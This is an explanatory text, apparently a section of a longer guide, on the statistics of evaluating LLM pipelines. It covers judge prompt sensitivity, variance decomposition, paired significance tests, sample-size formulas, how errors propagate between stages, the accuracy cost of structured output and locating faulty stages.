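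A correct answer in an unexpected format is only a scoring problem if the rest of the pipeline can use it. If a new template leads a model to write "twelve hundred and fifty euros" and the next program expects digits, the pipeline fails even though a judge would mark the answer correct. A team can score the same replies twice, once with the pipeline's own parser and once leniently. The difference between the two scores is the loss caused by the format of the replies.

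### Judges react to wording too

A judge is a model with a prompt. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) responded to Hua and colleagues by measuring how much a judge's verdicts depend on the wording of its instructions. They gave 25 judges 880 items, each with two differently worded instructions for the same decision. Because a model can disagree with itself even on an identical prompt, they also gave each judge every instruction a second time, unchanged, and counted only the disagreement between wordings that exceeded the disagreement between identical prompts.

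Rewording the prompt reduced agreement by 18.1 points when the judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, and by 5.7 points when they decided whether a statement was true. The losses were 4.5 and 3.4 points when they chose the better of two texts. Claude Haiku repeated its coherence rating 99.8% of the time with the same prompt and 79.2% with the reworded one. After the researchers allowed for the fact that judges from the same company tend to behave similarly, only the first two losses were clearly above 2 points, their threshold for a meaningful effect.

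These results do not overturn those of Hua and colleagues, whose judge had the correct answer. Its verdicts agreed closely with the students' (0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and replacing it with GPT-4o-mini changed little. The judges in *JudgeSense* had no answer key, and choosing the better of two replies without one is riskier. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark partly because the correct text always came first, so a judge that always chose the first text looked perfect. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini preferred the same reply under two equivalent prompts on only seven of ten questions.

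### Splitting the variation into parts

Answers vary because some questions are harder than others, because the format changes, and because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's choices, to zero does not fully remove the last source, since the order of calculations on parallel hardware can vary. The law of total variance separates the three:

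total variance = variance between questions + average variance between formats within a question + average variance between runs of the same prompt

Suppose a model answers four questions in two formats, with two runs of each. A right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. (These results are invented.)

| Question | CSV, run 1 | CSV, run 2 | JSON, run 1 | JSON, run 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
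| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Half of the 16 answers are right, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

1. Between questions: the averages 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 differ from the overall average by 0.5, 0, 0 and 0.5. The mean of the squares is 0.125, or 50% of the total.
2. Between formats: only question B has different averages in CSV (1) and JSON (0), which gives it a variance of 0.25. Averaged over four questions, this is 0.0625, or 25%.
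3. Between runs: only question C changes from run to run. Its two formats each have a variance of 0.25, and the other six combinations have none. The average over all eight is 0.0625, the remaining 25%.

With run 1 alone, question C looks the same as question B, right in CSV and wrong in JSON. The format's share then doubles to 50%, and the gap between the formats grows from 25 points to 50. This is why the shares that Romanou and colleagues reported from single runs are upper limits. A real study would need more questions and more than two runs to estimate the shares well.

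*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) makes a finer split of this kind. On MMLU, prompt wording accounted for 2.7% of the uncertainty in the average score, and accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3% with four prompts. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and as a result, many replies were cut off before they reached an answer. Messing excluded this prompt. Counting the cut-off replies as wrong would have raised prompt wording's share of the uncertainty to 70%.

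In a safety test scored by three judge models, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the uncertainty and the wording of the prompt alone for less than 0.5%. Error estimates that ignored such choices were 53–70% too small in Messing's tests on safety and political ideology. Adding test questions does not reduce the error that comes from using only one judge and one prompt.

The shares of variation due to the prompt and to repeated runs also depend on the task. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each. The prompt explained 36% of the variation in how original the ideas were, but only 4% of the variation in how many there were. Differences between runs of the same prompt explained 11% and 34%, respectively.

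The prompts that raised originality mostly added new content, such as telling the model to act as the most creative person on the planet. The four prompts with minor changes, including a rewording, a different order and spelling errors, did about as well as the original.

### Why the best score minus the worst misleads

The spread between the highest and lowest scores is positive even if every format is equally good, because scores vary by chance. If seven formats each have a true accuracy of 50% and a researcher tests each on its own sample of 125 questions, the standard deviation of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 125), or 4.5 points. The highest and lowest of the seven scores lie 2.7 standard deviations apart on average, so the expected spread is about 12 points.

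| Equally good formats | Expected spread, 125 questions each | Expected spread, 1,000 questions each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 7 | 12.1 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 13.8 | 4.9 |
| 30 | 18.3 | 6.5 |

If all the formats get the same questions and the results for any two have a correlation of 0.7, the spread expected from noise alone for seven formats and 125 questions falls from 12.1 to about 6.6 points. A spread of that size could still be mistaken for a real format effect.

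The winner's score is also inflated. The best of the seven formats would score about 56% on average, but a team that adopted it would then see its accuracy fall back to 50%. A company that tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best result inflates its score in the same way. Messing cites a study that counted 27 private versions of Llama 4 on one public leaderboard before launch.

Two inexpensive checks can guard against mistaking noise for a format effect. A researcher can run one format seven times, unchanged, and measure the spread in scores. A better check is to pick the best and worst formats on half of the questions and measure the gap between them on the other half, where the selection does not inflate it.

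### Testing two formats on the same questions

McNemar's test uses only the questions that the model gets right in one format and wrong in the other. If the format makes no difference, these flips should go either way equally often, like tosses of a fair coin. Suppose that out of 500 questions, 30 are right only with CSV and 15 only with JSON. With b and c as the two counts, the test statistic is

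χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (30 − 15)² / (30 + 15) = 225 / 45 = 5.0

The p-value is about 0.025, meaning that equally good formats would produce a split at least this uneven about 2.5% of the time. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses this formula. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a more cautious version, which subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring and here gives 4.36 and a p-value of 0.037. Counting the coin tosses exactly gives 0.036, and this method is the safest when there are few flips. In the earlier example, with 10 questions right only with CSV and 4 right only with JSON, the exact p-value is 0.18, so that gap could easily be chance.

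Whether a borderline difference counts as significant can depend on whether the p-value is approximate or exact. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) describes two models that differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions. The difference was significant at the usual 0.05 level by the approximate formula (p = 0.049) but not by the exact count (p = 0.054).

A bootstrap estimates a range for the size of the effect. A program draws 500 questions at random from the original 500, allowing repeats and keeping each question's CSV and JSON results together, then calculates the gap between the two formats. It repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the gaps forms an interval, which for the 30–15 example runs from about 0.4 to 5.6 points around the measured 3.0.

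The same method works when the model has answered each question several times, as long as the program draws each question with all its answers instead of drawing single answers. If many questions concern the same document, the program should draw whole documents, because the model tends to get those questions right or wrong together.

Rerunning each format and averaging the scores makes smaller differences between formats detectable. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates how large a gap between two models must be to be significant on HumanEval's 164 coding problems, when each model solves about half of them. The gap must be about 11 points if the models get different problems, 8 if they get the same problems, and only 2 to 4 if the scores are also averaged over many runs.

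Messing found that reruns were a waste of money on MMLU, where adding questions reduced the error far more. This is compatible with Wang's result, because Messing estimated one average score and Wang estimated the difference between two. Question difficulty largely cancels out in a difference but not in a single average, so variation between runs makes up a larger part of the error in a difference.

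### How many questions, and how many formats

Kotawala gives the standard formula for the number of questions needed. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the 0.05 level, it can be written as

questions needed ≈ 7.85 × (f − d²) / d²

Here d is the true gap and f is the share of questions that flip in either direction. With f at 9%, as in the example, detecting a 5-point gap takes about 275 questions, a 3-point gap about 780, and a 1-point gap about 7,100. The example's 500 questions were too few to detect a 3-point gap reliably. In Kotawala's own example, two models score 65% and 60% and disagree on about a third of the questions, so detecting the 5-point gap takes 1,028 questions.

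Many published comparisons do not meet this standard. Kotawala compared the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions, and found that four of the nine gaps between adjacently ranked models were too small to detect reliably.

Comparing more formats calls for a stricter significance threshold, since each extra test is another chance of a false positive. Seven formats make 21 pairs. If none of them differed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 66%. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.0024 for 21 pairs. A 30–15 split would then no longer count as significant, and the number of questions needed for the 3-point gap would rise from about 780 to 1,490. Holm's method is less strict because it applies the 0.0024 threshold only to the smallest p-value and relaxes it for each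 larger one.

A team can avoid much of this correction by deciding in advance which comparisons matter. If it only wants to know whether any of six alternatives beats its current format, it must correct for only six tests instead of 21. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), which compares three prompts for classifying documents, first tests whether the prompts differ overall, then applies the exact McNemar test to each pair with Holm's correction. With 38,377 documents, it could measure differences to within about 0.35 points, but with 1,001 documents, only to within 1.2 to 2.4 points.

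Statistical tests cannot detect a faulty scorer, such as the parser that raised the score of only one of the two instructions Canedo compared.

### What a trustworthy report contains

A reader who wants to rely on a reported format effect needs the following information:

- The exact text of every format tested, including the ones that made no difference, and confirmation that each carries the same facts.
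- The number of questions, the number of runs per question, and how many answers changed when the same prompt was run again.
- The number of questions that flipped in each direction, with an interval for the gap and a correction for the number of formats compared.
- The scoring rule, the share of replies that it could not read in each format, and the result with a second rule. If a judge did the scoring, the report should include its prompt and how often it agreed with people.
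- For a best format chosen from many, its score on questions that played no part in the choice.

For the invented example, the main results might fit in four sentences: "CSV scored 3.0 points higher than JSON on 500 questions (95% interval 0.4 to 5.6; 30 flips favored CSV and 15 favored JSON; exact p = 0.036; one planned comparison). Rerunning the CSV prompt unchanged flipped 28 answers. The parser failed on 3 CSV replies and 5 JSON replies. With those eight marked by hand, the gap was 2.6 points." Of these results, published comparisons most often omit the rerun. Here it means that more than half of the 45 flips between CSV and JSON could be ordinary variation between runs.

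## How do faults pass from stage to stage, and how can the faulty stage be found?

A pipeline can fail often even when each stage looks reliable. Suppose an invoice system has five stages, each correct 95% of the time. If any error spoils the result, errors are independent across stages, and no stage corrects another's mistakes, the system gets 0.95^5, or 77%, of the invoices right. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) applies the same formula to longer chains, where steps that are 99% reliable give a 90.4% chance of success over ten steps and 36.6% over 100.

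Real pipelines can do better than this formula predicts because later stages repair some errors, or worse because some errors grow or pass every check undetected.

### When later stages repair errors

Suppose each stage still spoils 5% of the correct inputs it receives but also repairs a share r of the faulty ones. If a share c of the results is correct before a stage, the share afterwards is

0.95 × c + r × (1 − c)

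With r at 30%, five stages give 87% instead of 77%. A much longer pipeline would level off near 86% instead of falling towards zero.

How often a stage can repair an earlier error depends on its input. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) describes pipelines in which one model answered a multiple-choice question, a second answered it after seeing the first answer, and a third reviewed the result. All three received the original question. In the two pipelines that began with GPT-4o, 213 of its 526 first answers to a set of exam questions were wrong, but only 84 of the final answers were.

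Barrak reports that no model repaired more than 10.0% of answers in either later role, which seems to contradict this. The percentages match whole numbers of questions only if they are shares of all exam answers, including those that needed no repair. The same model in the same role spoiled 0.25% of the answers, and the highest rate for any model was 1.9%.

Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2026), in *From Logs to Faults*, found similar repairs in 1,500 runs of five open-source RAG pipelines. Two language models judged whether each stage had worked properly, and a third settled their disagreements. At least one stage was faulty in 551 runs, but 202 of those still ended with a correct answer. The researchers also planted faults in 634 sound runs, and the judges found a fault at the intended stage in only 345. Misspelling or shortening the search query almost always caused a fault, while many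 faults planted in later stages had no visible effect. For example, moving the key passage down the list did no harm if it still reached the model that wrote the answer.

A later stage can hide an earlier fault by making up for it, and the fault may then cause errors on other questions. Naveed and colleagues describe a company chatbot that correctly explains what "GDPR" stands for, although its search missed the passage with the definition. The model had learned the answer in training, but the same search fault would spoil its answer to a question about the company's own procedures.

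### When errors slip past every check

Errors in different stages are rarely independent, since a bad scan can cause errors in the converter, the search and the model. If the same few documents cause all the failures, more runs finish without any error than the formula for independent errors predicts. But dependence is a problem when a pipeline relies on several checks, because errors that escape one check tend to escape the others.

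Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, measured how faults pass through a pipeline that wrote financial reports. One model extracted figures from company filings, and others calculated changes, wrote the text and reviewed it. Each later model received only the previous one's output. The researchers altered 346 figures after the first stage, for example by raising or lowering a dollar amount by 15–40%.

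In one version, a program checked the figures at each of the three hand-overs and passed corrections on. Separately, the checks missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of the errors. Together they missed 23.1%, compared with the 10.6% expected if their misses were independent. The first check alone caught 75.4%, and the other two added only 1.5 percentage points because the first had already caught nearly all the errors they caught.

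Errors also became harder to recognise as they passed through the stages. In Singh and Pawar's example, a false cost of $71.2 billion leads the next model to calculate a false growth rate, and the model after that attributes the growth to supply problems. GPT-4o, without access to the filings, flagged 72.0% of the planted errors after the first stage and 50.9% after the last.

With checks at every hand-over, 16.2% of the planted errors survived into the final report, compared with 58.4% with one check at the end and 60.7% with no check. Singh and Pawar conclude that timing matters more than method, but the final check could only detect errors, since no later stage was there to correct them. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of a check's timing from the effect of being able to correct what it finds. In about a third of the cases the early checks caught, the wrong figure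 disappeared but the next model did not put in the right one. The reports' quality rating also fell with early checks, from 4.44 to 3.93 out of 5.

### Valid JSON, useless content

Programs that receive a model's output often check only its structure. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (Rahman, 2026) proposes measuring separately whether the evidence that reaches a stage is complete, consistent and usable enough for that stage's job. The experiment used 60 cases based on consumer complaints about financial companies. One model, GLM-5.2, made a decision on each case, audited it, and then handled the case as an escalation.

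Each case came in four versions: the clean evidence, a compressed version that lost details, a version with pieces missing, and a version with conflicting information. The table shows how often a program could parse the output of each stage and find the required fields.

| Evidence | Decision | Audit | Escalation | Valid outputs that counted as successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 50.8% | 51.7% | 41.7% | All |
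| Compressed | 85.0% | 80.0% | 71.7% | None |
| Pieces missing | 58.3% | 68.3% | 53.3% | None |
| Conflicting | 79.3% | 88.1% | 62.7% | None |

Valid outputs became more common as the evidence got worse, while the success rate fell to zero. A team that monitored only the parser would have concluded that the damaged evidence improved the system. The rise in valid outputs may mean little, because about half of the outputs were invalid even with clean evidence, which left a lot of room for improvement.

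The zeros also need careful interpretation, because an output counted as successful only if the model had given a positive verdict in a field called `validity_judgment`. No person or outside program judged the content. If a model noticed a gap in the evidence and rightly reported it, its output may therefore have counted as a failure.

The audit stage flagged the evidence as degraded in all 141 valid audits of damaged cases, though six of these audits also carried a marker for false reassurance. The escalation stage recovered none of the 112 damaged cases for which it gave a valid output. This result, from one run of one model, shows that detecting a fault does not repair it. It does not show that repair is impossible, because Rahman did not test an escalation stage that could fetch the missing evidence or ask a person.

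Errors tended to occur in the same cases. Of the 60 cases, 17 passed all three stages, compared with about 7 expected if the stages had succeeded independently.

Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes the opposite case, a prototype whose parser never reported an error. The prototype gave a model the log of a work shift and asked for a JSON summary for dashboards and the next crew. All the outputs were valid JSON, but none met the data contract, the agreed list of sections that every summary must contain and fill. Some sections lacked their fields and others held empty lists, so a crew member could not have told whether the shift had been quiet or a record had been lost.

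The engineers checked whether each field's value in the summary was already in the log. More than half were, including times, severity levels and record numbers. They had ordinary software copy these values and left the model to classify each record and choose its section. Software then joined the copied values to the model's output by record number. If the model returned a different value for a copied field, the software kept the original and logged the discrepancy. This raised the share of summaries that met the contract from 0% to 47%.

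### What a hand-over leaves out

A stage can do exactly what its prompt asks and still pass on too little. Suppose a contract sets a basic fee of €400 and a support fee that is a quarter of the basic fee. If the first stage is asked to list only the numbers in the contract, the next stage receives "400" and "a quarter" but not what the quarter applies to.

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, measured how much accuracy pipelines lose in such hand-overs. They compared pipelines in which each later stage received only the previous stage's output with the same pipelines when each later stage also received the original maths problem. On 200 competition problems, gemma-3-12B in a four-stage pipeline scored 15.0% without the original problem and 55.5% with it, while a single call scored 79.5%. The model's loss was the largest in their main set of tests, but 17 of 20 open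 models lost a clearly measurable amount on the same problems.

Prompt length did not explain the recovery. On another set of problems, the researchers added text with the same layout as the original problem but with nearly all the words replaced by blanks, and accuracy did not improve.

In a three-stage pipeline, one stage had to list the quantities and the question. Also asking it to keep "every relationship stated between them" cut gemma-3-12B's loss from 36.5 points to 7.0. The loss fell for all nine models tested on the competition problems.

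If only one later stage can receive the original problem, it should be the one after the hand-over that loses information. For all seven models tested, on both sets of problems, this worked better than giving the problem to the stage before that hand-over. On the competition problems, giving it to the earlier stage was worse than not repeating the problem at all. Bu and colleagues also tried to predict which stage the wording of the prompts would harm most, but their rule failed a test they had fixed in advance, so they recommend measuring each stage.

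### The cost of asking for a structured answer

The format of a hand-over can also affect the work that precedes it. Tam and colleagues (2024) found that models reasoned less accurately when they had to answer in formats such as JSON or XML, and that stricter requirements lowered accuracy further. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested newer models and separated two possible causes, the request for a format and constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the format as the model writes.

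Ten models answered competition maths problems, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. They answered freely, with a request for JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, or with that request plus constrained decoding. The table shows average accuracy over the three tests and the change in points.

| Model | Free answer | Format request | Request and constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (open) | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
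| Qwen3-8B (open) | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B (open) | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B (open) | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B (open) | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano (open) | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

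In the open models, the format request reduced accuracy more than constrained decoding did. With the fullest prompt, the request lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, test and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 already showed it with the request alone. Constrained decoding raised the share of correctly formatted replies from 55.7% to 92.2%, but it did not recover the accuracy lost to the request.

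On average, the three newer closed models did no worse with the request. GPT-5.4-nano did much worse when constrained decoding enforced a format other than JSON. Its maths score fell by 59 points with XML, because it filled the answer field with placeholders instead of solving the problem. Lee and colleagues suspect that its developers trained it for constrained JSON only.

The scoring method also affected these results. The average loss on the maths problems was 10.1 points when an automatic program scored the answers, but 6.6 points with a judge model that could recognise correct answers inside the markup.

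Asking for a formatted reply may lower accuracy by shortening the model's reasoning. The formatted reply was shorter than the free one in 71% of cases, and correct answers were most likely to turn wrong when the length changed a lot in either direction. Letting the model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second call recovered most of the loss. With this method, accuracy was higher than that of the free answers, or within a point of it, in 17 of 18 combinations of open model and test. The second call roughly doubles the number of tokens. Turning on a model's reasoning step also helped, but it significantly lowered accuracy in 11 of 72 comparisons, compared with 2 for the second call.

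*Capacity, Not Format* seems to contradict the result for Claude Haiku 4.5, since a long JSON template lowered Haiku's score on hard maths problems from 88.7% to 52.5%. Most of this loss came from a limit of 2,048 tokens per reply, which cut off 49% of the JSON answers. With a limit of 8,192, the same as in *The Format Tax*, Haiku scored 84.0%. The template also contributed by requiring separate fields for the known values, the approach and a check of every step. A template with a single field for reasoning did not lower Haiku's accuracy.

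GPT-4o-mini, an older model, fell from 62.3% to 34.3% with the long template, and raising the token limit hardly helped, so the limit does not explain every loss. The model scored only 10% when it had to submit its answer through a tool call, because it then answered without any reasoning. Reasoning first and formatting afterwards recovered 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% either way. A pipeline that needs JSON can therefore usually get it with little loss of accuracy if the model has room to reason before it fills in the fields.

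### Finding the fault by substitution

An end-to-end score shows that a pipeline fails, but not where. To find out, a team can replace the output of one stage with gold input for the next and measure how much the final score improves. Suppose a company tests an assistant that answers questions about scanned contracts (the figures are invented):

1. As built, it answers 62% of the questions correctly.
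2. With gold text in place of the converter's output, and everything else unchanged, it answers 74%. Conversion errors therefore cost 12 points.
3. With gold text and gold retrieval, meaning passages that people have picked because they contain the answer, it answers 86%. The search costs another 12 points even when the text is clean.
4. The remaining 14 points belong to whatever comes after the search, including the model's answers, the parser, the scorer and any mistakes in the reference answers.

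The 12 points for conversion combine two effects, since bad text can harm both the search and the model's reading of the passages. To separate them, the company could search the gold text but give the model the converter's version of the passages found. If that scored 70%, the search would account for 8 of the 12 points.

The order of the substitutions also changes the result. If the company had first replaced the search results with the right passages, those passages would still have contained the converter's damaged text, and the score might have risen only to 66%.

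| | Converter's text | Gold text |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline's own search | 62% | 74% |
| Gold retrieval | 66% | 86% |

When the search is repaired first, it accounts for 4 points of the loss and conversion accounts for 20. Both this breakdown and the previous one are correct. Finding the right clause helps little if the converter has garbled the amount in it, so repairing the search helps mainly once the text is sound. Repairing conversion alone gains 12 points and repairing the search alone gains 4, but repairing both gains 24.

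Averaging a stage's gain over the possible orders of repair gives its Shapley value, which here is 16 points for conversion and 8 for the search. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) calculates these values for the parts of an agent by swapping a stronger model into different combinations of them. On algebra problems, upgrading one combination of three parts raised the success rate from 21.6% to 78.0%, while upgrading another combination of two parts left it at 21.2%. A company that can make only one repair should still compare the single-repair gains in the table, 12 points for conversion and 4 for the search, because the Shapley values include gains that depend on making both repairs.

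Each added stage doubles the number of combinations, so testing all of them for five stages takes 32 tests. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) ran all 32 for five components of an agent and found that repeatedly adding whichever component looked best was an unreliable way to choose among them.

A stage may still be faulty even if substituting correct output for its own changes nothing. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (Alzahrani, 2026) shows this with a simulated investment system that contains no language model. Giving one component perfect knowledge of the market's state made no measurable difference. That component passed on only 29% of the difference between good and bad markets, so it would have hidden almost any improvement made before it. Alzahrani records such results as unresolved. In the contract assistant, gold text would likewise seem useless if a later step cut off the passages before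 they reached the model.

Gold input also shows an upper limit on accuracy that no real converter may reach. To estimate the gain from buying a product, a team can test the pipeline with that product swapped in, as Sun and colleagues did when they compared OCR systems with the same search and answer model. If both conditions use the same questions and a fifth of the answers change between right and wrong, reliably detecting a 12-point gap takes about 100 questions, by the formula in the previous section.

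### Finding the fault in the logs

Gold input takes a lot of work to make, and it does not exist for the questions customers ask every day. Developers can often find the faulty stage without it by checking a log of what each stage received and returned. Naveed and colleagues describe a chatbot that tells an employee the documents do not mention parental leave. The developer suspects the search, but the log shows that the model received the passage stating the number of days and did not use it.

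In their 1,500 runs, 357 answers were wrong, and 252 of those (71%) came from runs with a fault before the model wrote its answer. Their tool, RAGLog, looks for such faults by combining fixed rules with checks by a small model, and costs about half a cent per run. It found the faulty stages with an F1 score of 0.73, compared with 0.58 for Claude Code and 0.52 for Codex, two general coding agents that received the same logs. On planted faults, the scores were much closer, at 0.84 for RAGLog, 0.80 for Claude Code and 0.82 for Codex. All these scores measure agreement with labels assigned by language models that had the reference answers.

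Barrak's rule for assigning blame is simpler, but it requires knowing the correct answer. Barrak assigns each error to the stage at which the answer last turned from right to wrong, or to the first stage if the answer was never right. A question that is too hard for every model therefore counts against the first stage, so a high error count there does not prove that replacing that stage would help.

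Microsoft's engineers found their remaining faults by comparing the failed summaries with the inputs instead of reading the outputs one by one. Of their 15 synthetic test logs, every one that still failed contained no system conditions recorded by the operator. The software wrote nothing when an input was empty, which left required sections blank. They changed it to state what it had examined and that it had found nothing, and the share of summaries that met the contract rose from 47% to 73% and then to 100%. The contract requires every section to have content but does not test whether the model put each record in the right section.
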